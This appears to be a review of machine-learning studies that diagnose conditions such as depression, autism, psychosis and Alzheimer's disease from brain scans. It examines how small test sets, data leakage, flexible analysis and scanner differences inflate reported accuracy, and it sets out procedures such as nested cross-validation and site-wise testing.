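*From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviews 278 Alzheimer's studies published since 2016. About 4% of them (roughly 11) tested a model on an independent cohort. The review includes models that use blood tests, cognitive scores and other data as well as MRI.

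The figure for ADHD is similar. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) cites an earlier review in which only 7% of prediction models had been externally validated and 67% had a high risk of bias. These models were not limited to brain imaging either.

Psychosis research has a better record on external testing. In the 2023 meta-analysis by Porter and colleagues, 21 of the 93 studies reported performance on an external dataset. Models based on resting-state connectivity averaged 76% sensitivity and 81% specificity in internal tests, and 75% and 74% in external ones. For structural MRI, the averages fell from 73% and 77% to 66% and 69%. These declines are modest, but the internal and external averages come from different sets of studies, and researchers who arrange an external test may also be more careful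 in other ways.

Studies that try to predict who will develop psychosis also have small samples. Martinotti, Piro and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, reviewed 25 studies of people at very high risk. The studies averaged 97 participants, of whom 25 developed psychosis. Models that combined several types of scan were 78 to 85% accurate. Across all the studies reviewed, predicting that nobody would develop psychosis would have been right 74% of the time.

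The 2025 review *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction* reports that many promising results from small autism studies have not been replicated in independent samples, though it gives no comparable count. It also reports that most studies recruited fairly uniform groups, with too few women and too few people with intellectual disability.

### Chance, selective publication and flexible analysis

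According to *Cross-validation failure* (2017), an earlier empirical study found that cross-validation estimates of accuracy in neuroimaging were typically off by around 10 percentage points in either direction. Chance alone would therefore make accuracies from small studies vary more, but their average would rise only if disappointing results were less likely to be published.

A rough calculation shows how much chance and selective publication could explain. Suppose the true accuracy is 62%, the middle of the range from the depression competition, and each prediction is independent. A study that tests 20 people then has a 7% chance of observing an accuracy of 80% or more. With 40 people the chance is about 1%, and with 100 it is close to zero. Cross-validated scores vary somewhat more than this, so the real chances are higher. But if chance and selective publication were the only causes,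 each published 80% result from a study of 40 people would imply dozens of weaker, unpublished results. That seems like too many for these two causes to explain the whole pattern.

Direct evidence of publication bias is mixed. Porter and colleagues looked for it with funnel plots, which show each study's result against its precision. The less precise studies should scatter evenly around the average, but one side of the plot will be sparse if journals or authors have held back weak results from small studies. Egger's test found this asymmetry for every type of scan, but Peters' test did not. Egger's test can give false alarms with the performance measure used here, and asymmetry can also come from poor methods or real differences between studies.

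A researcher can try many combinations of atlas, cleaning procedure, model and settings, and keep the one with the best cross-validated score. This makes high scores much more likely than calculated above.

In the autism challenge, competitors could see their cross-validated scores on the public data throughout the contest. These scores rose over time, but performance on the hidden data hardly improved. Models with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on the hidden set, but those that scored above 0.8 in public did not keep their advantage. Deep learning entries overfitted especially strongly. Competitors overfitted even though they knew that only the hidden data would decide the prizes. A laboratory working alone on a small dataset has no hidden test score, so it would publish the equivalent of the public score.

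### Leakage

Leakage can produce high scores at any sample size, but it would create an inverse relation between sample size and score only if it were more common or inflated scores more in small studies. Reviews can rarely establish this, because articles often omit the details that would reveal a leak.

Among the autism studies that Quaak and colleagues collected, five used data from more than 1,000 ABIDE participants and reported accuracies between 64% and 70%. A sixth used 1,054 participants from the same collection and reported a suspiciously high 94%. The researchers had selected the 1,000 most useful connectivity features before training the network, and the reviewers could not tell whether this selection used only the training set. If the selection also used the test set, information about the test labels would have leaked into the choice of features.

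In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited an autism pipeline with a reported accuracy of 99.9% and found five sources of data leakage. After they fixed all five, models using fMRI had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68. Most of the original score came from questionnaire datasets rather than brain scans, and in those datasets adding up the answers gives the label.

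Accuracies close to 100% are also doubtful because some of the diagnoses used as labels are wrong. Schnack and Kahn estimate that these errors alone lower the achievable accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so a model that agrees with nearly every label may be detecting something other than the illness.

### Are small samples easier to classify?

Schnack and Kahn propose that many of the high scores are genuine. A study that needs 30 patients can choose people of similar age and illness history, while one that needs several hundred has to relax its criteria and recruit from a wider area. The larger study's patients may differ in which parts of the brain the illness affects, so no single pattern identifies them all. On this view, a small study's score can be accurate for the kind of patients it recruited, even if its model works poorly elsewhere.

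They turned the idea into a simple model. Let *d* be the distance between the average classifier outputs for patients and controls, divided by the spread within each group. If the outputs are normally distributed, accuracy is Φ(d/2). Now suppose there are two subgroups of patients, and let *f* measure the overlap between the brain patterns that distinguish each from controls, with 1 meaning identical patterns and 0 meaning nothing in common. A classifier trained on one subgroup and tested on the other has its *d* multiplied by *f*. For a classifier trained and tested on a mixture of the two, the multiplier is

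√((1 + f)/2).

With d = 2, a classifier is 84% accurate within a single subgroup. If the overlap is 0.5, its accuracy falls to 69% on the other subgroup, while a classifier trained on the mixture reaches 81%. Small, uniform studies should therefore report higher accuracy than large studies but lose more of it in new samples.

The few studies with an independent test sample fit this prediction only loosely. In the largest, with about 120 people per group, accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on the independent sample. It fell by more than 10 points in two smaller studies, although one of them used a scanner of a different strength for the test. In two other small studies, accuracy was higher on the new sample than on the original one, which Schnack and Kahn attribute to luck.

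The size of the decline is harder to explain. To match the published results, Schnack and Kahn drew a curve that assumes an overlap of *f* = 0, meaning that patient subgroups share no useful brain differences. When they estimated *f* from studies with an independent test sample, they got about 0.6 for the smaller studies and 0.95 for the largest. With *d* = 2 and *f* = 0.6, their formula never gives an accuracy below 78%, however many equally distinct subgroups are included, but the published figures fall below 70%. The estimates of *f* compare whole samples, each of which may already be a mixture, so *f* could be lower between pure subgroups. Differences in age, sex and image quality could lower accuracy further. The curve shows only that heterogeneity could produce the decline, and Schnack and Kahn acknowledge that publication bias and sampling error may contribute.

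Findings on Alzheimer's disease offer some support for their view. Schnack and Kahn note that classifiers for Alzheimer's seem to stay accurate even in very large samples, while accuracy falls with sample size for mild cognitive impairment, a less sharply defined condition. But chance would also inflate the results less when the disease signal is strong. With 40 test subjects, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 8 percentage points if the true accuracy is 62%, and 5 if it is 90%.

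Traut and colleagues interpret the autism challenge differently, arguing that sample size, not variation between patients, is the main limit on accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily as they added training data from sites with different recruitment policies, and they estimate that 10,000 people would bring the AUC to 0.83. The rise in accuracy shows that mixed training data can help a model classify a mixed population. Because the challenge's hidden test set was also mixed, this result does not contradict the claim that a model trained and tested on a narrow group would score higher.

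### Why surveys cannot separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict higher published accuracy in small studies, and all can predict a drop when someone tests the model on new people. A survey usually has only one result from each study, and small studies also differ from large ones in how they recruit, how many hospitals take part and how much their authors report. The reviewer cannot count unpublished studies or the analyses that a team tried and discarded. Under cross-validation, the training and test sets grow together, so it is impossible to tell which set's size matters.

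Entries in the depression competition may have scored lower than models in earlier studies because the test was stricter or because the patients were more varied. To separate these possibilities, researchers can draw many small random samples from one large dataset, as Flint and colleagues did with the competition data. This varies the sample size while keeping the patient population the same.

### What the difference means for a clinic

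Most classification studies have similar numbers of patients and controls, but in screening nearly everyone is healthy. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and 5% of the people taking it have the condition. Out of 1,000 people, 50 have the condition and the test detects 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 190 of the 950 who don't, so 40 of the 230 positive results, or 17%, are correct. In a study with equal numbers of patients and controls, 80% of the same test's positive results would be correct.

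If sensitivity and specificity were both 62%, about the level reached in the depression competition, only 8% of positive results would be correct at a prevalence of 5%. Raising the cut-off for a positive result reduces false alarms but misses more patients. At the strictest setting that Traut and colleagues describe, the combined autism model wrongly flags 3% of controls and detects 25% of people with autism. About three in ten of its positive results would be correct at the same prevalence.

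## Experiments on small test sets and leaked data

Unlike surveys, experiments can isolate the effect of sample size. Researchers have drawn small random samples from one large dataset, and have added known data leaks to otherwise sound analyses to measure how much the score changes.

### Small samples from one large depression dataset

Flint and colleagues used the structural scans from the 2018 depression competition. They dropped surplus patients at random, which left 934 people with depression and 934 controls, and described each person by the grey matter in 58,255 voxels. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to classify them. Like logistic regression, a linear SVM separates two groups with a flat boundary, but training places the boundary where the gap between the groups is widest. On the full dataset, it classified 61% of people correctly.

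They then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 samples at every sample size from 4 to 150, with equal numbers of patients and controls. They estimated the accuracy in each sample by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each person in turn is the test set and everyone else is the training set. In samples of 20 people, the estimates ranged from 10% to 95%.

Flint and colleagues ran two more experiments to separate the effects of training size and test size. In one, they trained classifiers on 4 to 150 people and always tested them on the same 300. In the other, they trained a single classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on groups of 4 to 150 drawn from a pool of 300.

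| What varied | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Range | Share of scores above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study (leave-one-out) | 20 | 56% | 15 points | 10–95% | 13% |
| Whole study (leave-one-out) | 100 | 60% | 6 points | 35–81% | 2% |
| Training set only | 20 | 59% | 7 points | 32–69% | 0% |
| Training set only | 100 | 64% | 3 points | 51–70% | 0% |
| Test set only | 20 | 67% | 11 points | 35–95% | 30% |
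| Test set only | 100 | 66% | 4 points | 51–79% | 13% |

The misleadingly high scores came from small test sets. Training on 20 people produced some poor classifiers, but none scored above 69% when tested on 300 people.

The errors went in both directions, and the average score was slightly lower in small samples than in large ones, so sampling error raises the published average only when results are reported selectively. Among the leave-one-out samples of 40 people, about 2% had scores above 75% and fewer than 1% had scores above 80%. If a depression study of that size reports a score above 80%, the score came from either a very lucky sample or something else, such as unusually uniform patients or data leakage.

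Flint and colleagues repeated the experiments with a dummy classifier, which ignores the scans and guesses each group in proportion to its size. Its true accuracy is 50%, but on test groups of 20 it scored from 15% to 85%. They also reran the test-set experiment with 48 other combinations of classifier and feature selection, including non-linear ones, and found much the same pattern.

### The binomial error of an accuracy

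Most of this spread follows from a short formula. Suppose a researcher tests a fixed classifier with true accuracy *p* on *n* people chosen independently. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The table applies it to a classifier with a true accuracy of 61%.

| People in test set | Standard error | Chance of scoring 70% or more |
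|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.9 points | 28% |
| 40 | 7.7 points | 16% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 4% |
| 300 | 2.8 points | under 0.1% |

About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, which for 100 people means roughly 10 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. *Cross-validation failure* warns that the standard error across folds, which many authors report, is much too small. The folds share most of their training data, so they are not independent repetitions of the study.

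For 100 test people, the formula gives a 4% chance of scoring 70% or more, but Flint and colleagues report 13%. The gap arises because the classifier in that experiment averaged 66% on the pool of 300, not 61%, according to the supplementary tables in their preprint. A pool of 300 has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a 5-point difference is unremarkable, but it makes high scores more common in every group drawn from the pool.

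A classifier with 66% accuracy has a 23% binomial chance of scoring 70% or more on a test set of 100, which is well above the published 13%. However, the published shares appear to exclude scores of exactly 70%, since the dummy classifier's results fit the formula only that way. Each group of 100 was also a third of the same 300 people, so the groups overlapped and varied less than independent samples would. Adjusting for both lowers the expected share to about 12%. A classifier that really is 61% accurate has a 4% chance of scoring 70% or more, so a test set of 100 protects against misleadingly high scores better than the published 13% suggests.

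Leave-one-out scores vary more than the formula predicts. With 20 people, their standard deviation was 15 percentage points, compared with 11 for the dummy classifier, probably because the 20 classifiers share nearly all their training data and tend to fail together when the sample is unrepresentative. Leave-one-out also slightly underestimates accuracy in balanced samples. Removing one patient from a sample of 10 patients and 10 controls leaves 9 patients among 19 people, so the dummy guesses "patient" only 47% of the time, which matches its average score.

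These errors matter most when researchers compare models. Menezes and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the Alzheimer's studies in their review had fewer than 100 participants, and concluded that many reported differences between architectures are no larger than random variation.

### What carries over to deep networks on fMRI

The binomial formula depends only on the accuracy and the number of people tested, so it applies to a deep network on fMRI as well as to a linear classifier on structural scans. The accuracy of a deep network tested on 20 people is therefore at least as uncertain as that of Flint's SVM. It may be more uncertain, since training the same network from different random starting weights can produce a different classifier.

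The results on training size apply less well to deep networks. The SVM's average accuracy rose from 59% when trained on 20 people to 64% when trained on 100, then stopped rising. Flint and colleagues infer that a few dozen people were enough to approximate a simple rule, and they expect models that can learn more complicated rules to need more. A deep network trained on 20 people might therefore be far less accurate than the SVM. A large, sound test set still wouldn't overstate the network's accuracy, because learning peculiarities of the training data doesn't help it classify new people.

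Random draws also differ from real recruitment. Schnack and Kahn proposed that small studies score well because their patients are alike. Flint and colleagues object that the wide spread of scores appeared in random samples, even with a classifier that made no use of the patients' data. That is a good argument that a high score doesn't require similar patients. But random sampling removes the difference in recruitment that Schnack and Kahn had in mind, so the experiment cannot measure how much that difference contributes.

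### Choosing features and settings on everyone's data

Some mistakes raise the average score, especially in small samples. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) first surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, 41 of them with brain imaging. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, much stronger than in the surveys of other disorders. Vabalas and colleagues suspected that many researchers had chosen features or model settings using all participants' data before cross-validating.

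The researchers tested the idea on simulated data that contained only noise. Each dataset had 20 to 1,000 people in two equal groups, with 50 random features unrelated to group, so any sound procedure should report an accuracy of about 50%. Every analysis selected a subset of the features and tuned the classifier's settings, but the analyses differed in which people's data these steps could use.

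Nested cross-validation keeps the test people out of both steps. In the ten-fold version that Vabalas and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Set aside a tenth of the people as the outer test fold.
2. Using only the other nine-tenths, select the features and compare settings by a second, inner cross-validation.
3. Train a model with the chosen features and settings on the nine-tenths and test it on the outer fold.
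4. Repeat with each tenth in turn, starting from scratch every time, and average the ten scores.

Vabalas and colleagues got scores of about 50% at every sample size with both nested cross-validation and a single held-out test set. When they selected features and settings using everyone's data before running ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, the scores were well above 50%. The excess was largest in the smallest samples and was still present at 1,000 people.

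Feature selection caused most of the bias. When it used data from all participants and only the tuning was nested, scores were significantly above chance at every sample size. When only feature selection was nested, the bias was small for the SVM and practically absent for logistic regression. Tuning could contribute more to the bias in a deep network, which has many settings to tune and often no separate feature selection step. In the simulations, a wider search over settings increased the SVM's bias.

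Vabalas and colleagues also simulated data with a real difference between the groups. Under nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 people, as expected when a model learns from more data. Under the faulty procedure, samples of fewer than 60 people often gave 100% accuracy. This mistake could produce the pattern in the surveys, because it inflates accuracy more in small studies than in large ones.

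The simulations had only 50 features, and the problem is much worse in a connectivity matrix with 79,800. Suppose a researcher with 20 patients and 20 controls picks the ten features that correlate best with diagnosis across all 40 people. If the features are independent noise, these ten will have chance correlations of about 0.6. A classifier that adds them up will classify roughly 99% of the 40 people correctly, and cross-validation will give a similar figure, because the researcher used the held-out people's data to choose the features.

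This leak depends on the labels, as *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) demonstrates with gene-activity data on Parkinson's disease. Ranking the measurements by their association with diagnosis in the full cohort raised a model's score from 0.71 to nearly perfect. Filtering them by their variance in the full cohort, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the score.

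Selecting features inside the folds avoids leaking test data, but in a small sample it will often pick the wrong features. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, related body mass index to grey matter in 3,401 structural scans. In the full sample, body mass index explained at most 3.6% of the variation in any voxel. In random samples of 25 people, the estimate for the voxel with this strongest relation averaged 9.1%. The estimate for a voxel with no relation averaged 5.6% and once reached 43%. Cross-validation showed that these estimates were inflated, because relations fitted in such small samples failed to predict anything in the held-out people. Even the strongest relation began to generalise only when the sample reached about 100 people.

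*Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, a later comparison across many sets of measurements from medical images, confirmed that simple cross-validation is strongly biased when the same data are used to choose a model and to score it. Nested cross-validation gave unbiased estimates, but only when the researchers obtained the final model by running the inner selection once more on all the data. The outer loop produces ten models, possibly with different features and settings, so its score describes the whole procedure rather than any one model. If a laboratory builds its final model in another way, the nested score is not a test of that model.

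Nested cross-validation removes the bias but not the sampling error. A laboratory can reintroduce bias by running the procedure for many networks and reporting the best score. If 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 61% and each has an independent test on 40 people, the best score will average about 75%. The inflation would be smaller in practice because networks tested on the same people tend to make the same mistakes.

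### The same person in training and test sets

A more obvious leak occurs when scans of one person appear in both the training and test sets. In *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, Naimur Rahman (2026) measured the effect of this leak in resting-state fMRI from 40 people. Twenty were healthy, and 20 were in the prodromal phase of Parkinson's disease, which comes before the movement symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. Most of these 20 had a sleep disorder that often precedes the disease.

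Rahman cut every fMRI volume into horizontal slices and gave each slice the diagnosis of the person it came from, which produced several thousand images from 40 people. He retrained four image-recognition networks that others had trained on photographs, and also tested an ensemble that averages the predictions of two of them.

In one version of the experiment, he assigned 70% of the slices to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, without regard to which person they came from. All the networks reached a test accuracy of about 99% or higher. Slices from the same position in the same head, taken a few seconds apart, are nearly identical, so a network only had to recognise the person.

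He then kept each person's slices together, with 32 people for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing.

| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 75.4% | 58.4% |
| Inception V3 | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| MobileNet V1 | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| Ensemble | 77.8% | 63.3% |

The fall from 99% to between 58% and 67% is far too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the subject-level figures themselves are very weak evidence of true accuracy. The test set has only four people, two from each group, and its thousands of slices add almost no information. A classifier that guesses once per person would get at least three right 31% of the time.

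Rahman repeated the subject-level split several times and selected the one with the highest test accuracy, on which MobileNet reached 81%. He presents this result as an optimistic upper bound. Across the splits, MobileNet's accuracy ranged from the high 50s to just over 80% and averaged in the mid-60s. The average may reflect a real signal, but the splits reuse the same 40 people, and Rahman gives no confidence interval.

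He also concludes that MobileNet, by far the smallest of the networks, generalises best. This is plausible because a smaller network should have lower variance, but a test set of four people is too small to rank the networks. MobileNet beat VGG19, the weakest network, by 9 percentage points. If each person supplied a quarter of the test slices, that gap equals about a third of one person's slices. A different choice of four people could easily reverse the order.

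Studies outside Parkinson's research also commonly put data from the same person in both the training and test sets. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* cites a survey that found incorrect splits in many studies applying deep learning to clinical EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. In structural MRI, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines public collections of brain-tumour images. One widely used source has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients. A derived benchmark included test images from this source, and 95.5% of them had another slice from the same patient in the training set. In a second benchmark, the figure was 100%.

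Removing duplicate images does not eliminate data leakage. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) points out that different slices from one patient can share anatomy, tumour shape and scanner settings.

### How much each kind of leak changes the score

Rahman's experiment shows an extreme case. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, compared several kinds of data leakage in four resting-state fMRI datasets of children and young people, each with about 400 to 8,000 participants. They predicted age, reasoning-test score and severity of attention problems from connectivity matrices with 268 parcels, using ridge regression on the 5% of connections most related to the outcome.

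Performance was measured as the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table gives results for one dataset, the Human Connectome Project Development study. The first row gives the correlation without leakage, and the other rows give changes from it.

| Leak | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Features selected on all participants | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
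| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Covariates removed using all participants | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Leaky feature selection and duplicated participants were the only leaks that inflated performance substantially, and they did so in all four datasets. Splitting relatives between training and test sets mattered slightly more in an all-twin sample, where it raised correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. Correcting for site differences on all participants together had almost no effect. Using everyone's data to remove the influence of covariates (other characteristics that might distort the prediction) made the models look worse than they were.

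Leaks distorted results most when the outcome was hard to predict from the brain data. Age is easy to predict from brain connectivity, and the leaks hardly changed its score. Attention problems could not be predicted in this dataset, but selecting features using all participants, including those in the test set, produced a correlation of 0.48, which many researchers would consider a success. Disease effects in psychiatry are usually weak, so leaks probably affect diagnosis more as they did attention problems than age.

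The effect of leakage depended heavily on sample size. Leaky feature selection had its smallest effect in the biggest dataset, with nearly 8,000 children, because with so many people the same features rank highest whichever folds the researcher uses. In random subsamples of 400 from the same dataset, it raised the correlation for reasoning by between 0.10 and 0.71. Other leaks had unpredictable effects in small samples. With 100 people, splitting relatives across folds changed the correlation by between −0.34 and +0.25. Taking the median over repeated random splits reduced most of these swings but did not remove the inflation from feature selection or duplicates.

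A leak can also change which connections seem to matter. Rosenblatt and colleagues correlated the weights of each leaky model with those of the model without a leak. When the leak was in feature selection, the median correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.72, depending on dataset and outcome. An author who interprets such a model's weights may describe connections that a sound analysis would not have picked out.

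The experiments used linear models to predict continuous outcomes and did not test neural networks or the prediction of diagnoses. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable because they can memorise data. It is uncertain how often the serious leaks occur. Rosenblatt and colleagues consider leaky feature selection rare, but they cite a review in which 10 of 57 brain-imaging prediction studies may have applied dimensionality reduction to all participants before splitting them into training and test sets. They also describe a 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, whose model had no predictive power once other researchers removed a feature-selection leak. The article had 254 citations and has since been retracted.

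### An autism pipeline with five leaks

Ubaida and colleagues audited an autism pipeline with a reported accuracy of 99.9%. They closed five data leaks and measured how the score changed as they did so. Their imaging data came from 871 people at 17 sites in the first ABIDE release, and 403 of these people had autism.

In the new design, Ubaida and colleagues held out one site at a time. They used four of the remaining 16 sites to choose between versions of the model, and data from 12% of the training participants to decide when to stop training. They then retrained the chosen version on all 16 sites and applied it once to the held-out site. The whole protocol took about an hour on one graphics processor.

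| Stage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 99.9% |
| Questionnaire datasets removed | 63.7% |
| Real model outputs used, and test site no longer used to choose the model | 55.7% |
| Rule for combining models fitted without the test site, and a better system reported | 64.6% |
| Site correction fitted without the test site | 63.2% |

Removing the questionnaires, whose answers give away the label, accounted for nearly all of the fall. The next step closed two leaks. The original code had kept whichever version of the network did best on the test site, and some of its "predicted probabilities" were random numbers generated from the true label. In the fourth row, Ubaida and colleagues switched from reporting a deep network alone to reporting a combination of an SVM and personal data such as age, sex and IQ, so the increase there does not mean that closing a leak improved the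 model.

The subtler leaks raised the AUC much less. Fitting the combining rule on the same people it would later classify raised it from 0.682 to 0.697. Using the held-out site's scans, without diagnoses, in the site correction raised the AUC of the combined system by 0.024 and that of one other model by 0.031, but did not improve the deep network. Rosenblatt and colleagues had found no benefit from leaky site correction. Ubaida and colleagues, however, compared it with leaving the new site uncorrected, so they point out that their result is an upper limit on the leak's effect. An increase of 0.02 or 0.03 is still as large as many published differences between architectures.

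After the data leaks were fixed, the deep network, a graph attention network, had an AUC of 0.648. This type of network treats parcels as points joined by their strongest connections and learns how much weight to give each connection. The SVM reached 0.679 using only about a quarter of the connections. The SVM also classified significantly more people correctly, but the confidence interval for the difference in AUC, −0.002 to 0.065, just includes zero.

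In the same benchmark, Ubaida and colleagues also measured overfitting directly. They trained the network on half the participants, and its accuracy on them was 30.5 percentage points higher than on the other half. They then used the confidence of its predictions to guess who had been in the training half. The AUC for this guess was about 0.71, higher than the AUC of 0.61 for detecting autism in the other half.

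Finally, Ubaida and colleagues trained models on 14 sites and tested them on the other three, which were among the four largest and had 359 people in total. Scores rose to 0.738 for the SVM and 0.706 for the network. These three sites had already been among the easier ones, with SVM scores between 0.72 and 0.80 when each was held out alone, so the rise probably reflects the choice of sites. Small sites gave extreme results, with an SVM AUC of 0.42 at a site with 15 people and 0.90 at one with 11, which is about what would be expected from sampling error.

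### Procedures that prevent each error

| Error | Prevention |
|---|---|
| Too few test people | Test on several hundred people, and report a confidence interval |
| One person in both training and test sets | Assign people to sets before cutting their scans into slices or time windows |
| Features, settings or corrections fitted with test data | Repeat these steps inside every training fold, as in nested cross-validation |
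| Best of many test scores reported | Compare models on the inner folds and use the test set once |
| Label computable from the inputs | Find out how the label was defined before training |

If a model's accuracy is about 61%, measuring it with a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points requires about 370 test participants. Few clinical groups can recruit that many, but Flint and colleagues suggest publishing the trained model so that other hospitals can test it on their own patients without sharing scans. Rosenblatt and colleagues advise repeating cross-validation at least 100 times with different random folds, which averages out variation from how the data are split but not from who took part in the study.

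Standard software can refit every step inside each fold automatically, which is safer than writing the code by hand. Rosenblatt and colleagues also recommend fixing the analysis plan in advance and sharing the code. When a result looks surprising, they recommend running the whole pipeline on synthetic data, because a pipeline that detects disease in pure noise has a leak.

How researchers should split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. Splitting by person is enough to estimate accuracy for new patients at the same hospitals, but to estimate accuracy at a new hospital, researchers have to hold out whole hospitals. In a sample with many twins or siblings, each family should stay in one set.

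## Studies across hospitals: scanner and personal differences

Accuracy often falls when researchers test a model on people from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The cause may be a different scanner, a different mix of patients, or a model that never learned anything about the disease. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know how much each source of variation affects a scan.

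### Why two scans differ

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Scanner | Manufacturer and model |
| Protocol | Time between volumes, voxel size |
| Recruitment | One hospital enrols children, another teenagers |
| Stable individual differences | Lasting features of a person's brain organisation |
| Run-to-run change | Alertness, mood, measurement noise |
| Head motion | Restlessness during the scan |
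| Disease | Altered connections in patients |

In most pooled datasets each person visits only one hospital, so the site effect mixes the effects of scanner, protocol and recruitment. Recruitment alone can make a large difference. In the ADHD-200 sample used by Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, the average age ranges from 8.8 years at a site in Oregon to 16.8 at the NeuroIMAGE site, so scans from these two sites would differ even if both used the same machine.

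### Scanning the same people at many hospitals

Researchers can separate scanner differences from personal differences by scanning the same volunteers at several hospitals. Suppose one volunteer has a correlation of 0.50 between two parcels at hospital A and 0.56 at hospital B, and another has 0.30 and 0.36. The hospitals differ by 0.06 and the volunteers by 0.20. If the first volunteer had visited only A and the second only B, the researchers would have measured 0.50 and 0.36, and could not have told how much of the 0.14 difference came from the volunteers and how much from the hospitals.

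Yamashita, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Computational mechanisms of neuroimaging biomarkers*, applied this idea to 84 healthy travellers from two Japanese projects covering 29 sites. In the older project, nine young men visited all 12 sites. In the newer one, 75 men and women each visited at least three of 17 sites. Each scan lasted ten minutes, and 1,565 passed quality checks.

For each of 71,631 connections, the researchers fitted the model

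z = participant effect + protocol effect + scanner effect + residual,

where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] is a rescaled correlation, close to *r* itself when the correlation is weak. The size of a source is the standard deviation of its estimated effects, for example across all the scanners. Yamashita and colleagues measured run-to-run change separately, in people who had at least six scans under identical conditions, spread over two or more days.

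The travellers were healthy, so the disease effects come from other people in the older project: 138 patients with depression, 109 with autism and 84 with schizophrenia, each group compared with an equal number of matched controls. The table gives the median across connections, and the first four rows use data from the newer project.

| Source | Median size |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run change | 0.138 |
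| Stable individual differences | 0.107 |
| Scanner | 0.026 |
| Protocol | 0.016 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.029 |
| Autism | 0.020 |
| Depression | 0.019 |

The results for the nine men were similar, with a somewhat larger scanner effect (0.037) and smaller individual differences (0.080), perhaps because the men were alike in age and sex. In both projects the residual was larger than any modelled effect. Run-to-run change probably accounts for much of the residual, since both were largest in the same connections.

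Yamashita and colleagues rank the sources of variation, from largest to smallest, as run-to-run change, individual differences, disease, scanner and protocol. The order of disease and scanner is uncertain. At the median connection, schizophrenia is the only disease with a larger effect than the scanner. The measures are also not quite comparable, because the disease figure is a difference between two group averages and the others are standard deviations. Part of the disease figure is sampling error. Given the variation between people and runs, two groups of 138 people with no true difference would typically differ by about 0.014 on a connection, not far below the 0.019 measured for depression.

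Disease effects exceeded 0.1 in about 0.5% of connections for depression, 0.3% for autism and 2.3% for schizophrenia, far more than sampling error would produce. But even in the 50 connections most affected by each disease, individual differences and run-to-run changes were about as large as the disease effect, so no single connection can reliably diagnose a person.

These sources of variation also affect different parts of the brain. Individual differences were largest in frontal and parietal regions, while run-to-run changes were largest in visual, sensory and motor regions. Scanner and protocol effects were concentrated near the top and bottom of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. If a saliency map highlights that region, differences in equipment are one possible reason.

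### How a sparse classifier reordered the sources

Yamashita and colleagues then asked how the same sources affect the output of a classifier that combines many connections. They trained 100 classifiers on different subsets of the data using the lasso, which sets most weights to zero, and averaged them. For depression, the balanced accuracy was 68% in nested cross-validation.

By comparison, a simple average of the 50 connections that differed most between patients and controls classified everyone as a patient. These connections had large disease effects, but adding them up with equal weights also added up the differences between people.

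The lasso can assign weights that make these differences cancel. If two connections tend to be strong in the same people, subtracting one from the other removes much of the personal difference. The disease effect remains as long as the disease changes the two connections by different amounts.

To measure the gain, the researchers divided the disease effect by the sum of the participant, run-to-run, scanner and protocol effects.

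| Depression signal | Ratio of disease effect to other effects |
|---|---|
| Median single connection | 0.06 |
| Average of the 50 connections most used by the lasso | 0.27 |
| Output of one lasso classifier | 0.74 |
| Average output of 100 classifiers | 0.97 |

In the final output, disease was the largest source of variation. Individual differences and run-to-run change were each less than half its size, and scanner and protocol effects were about a tenth. The reversal was incomplete because the two personal sources were still larger than the two technical ones.

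The researchers were surprised that run-to-run variation had shrunk, because the training data contained only one scan per person. But a single scan includes that day's deviation from the person's average, so a classifier that reduces the spread within each group tends to reduce both the differences between people and the variation between one person's runs.

The ratio of 0.97 is probably too high. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the disease effect on the same patients they had used to train the classifiers. Patients may also vary more from run to run than the healthy travellers did.

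### Head motion

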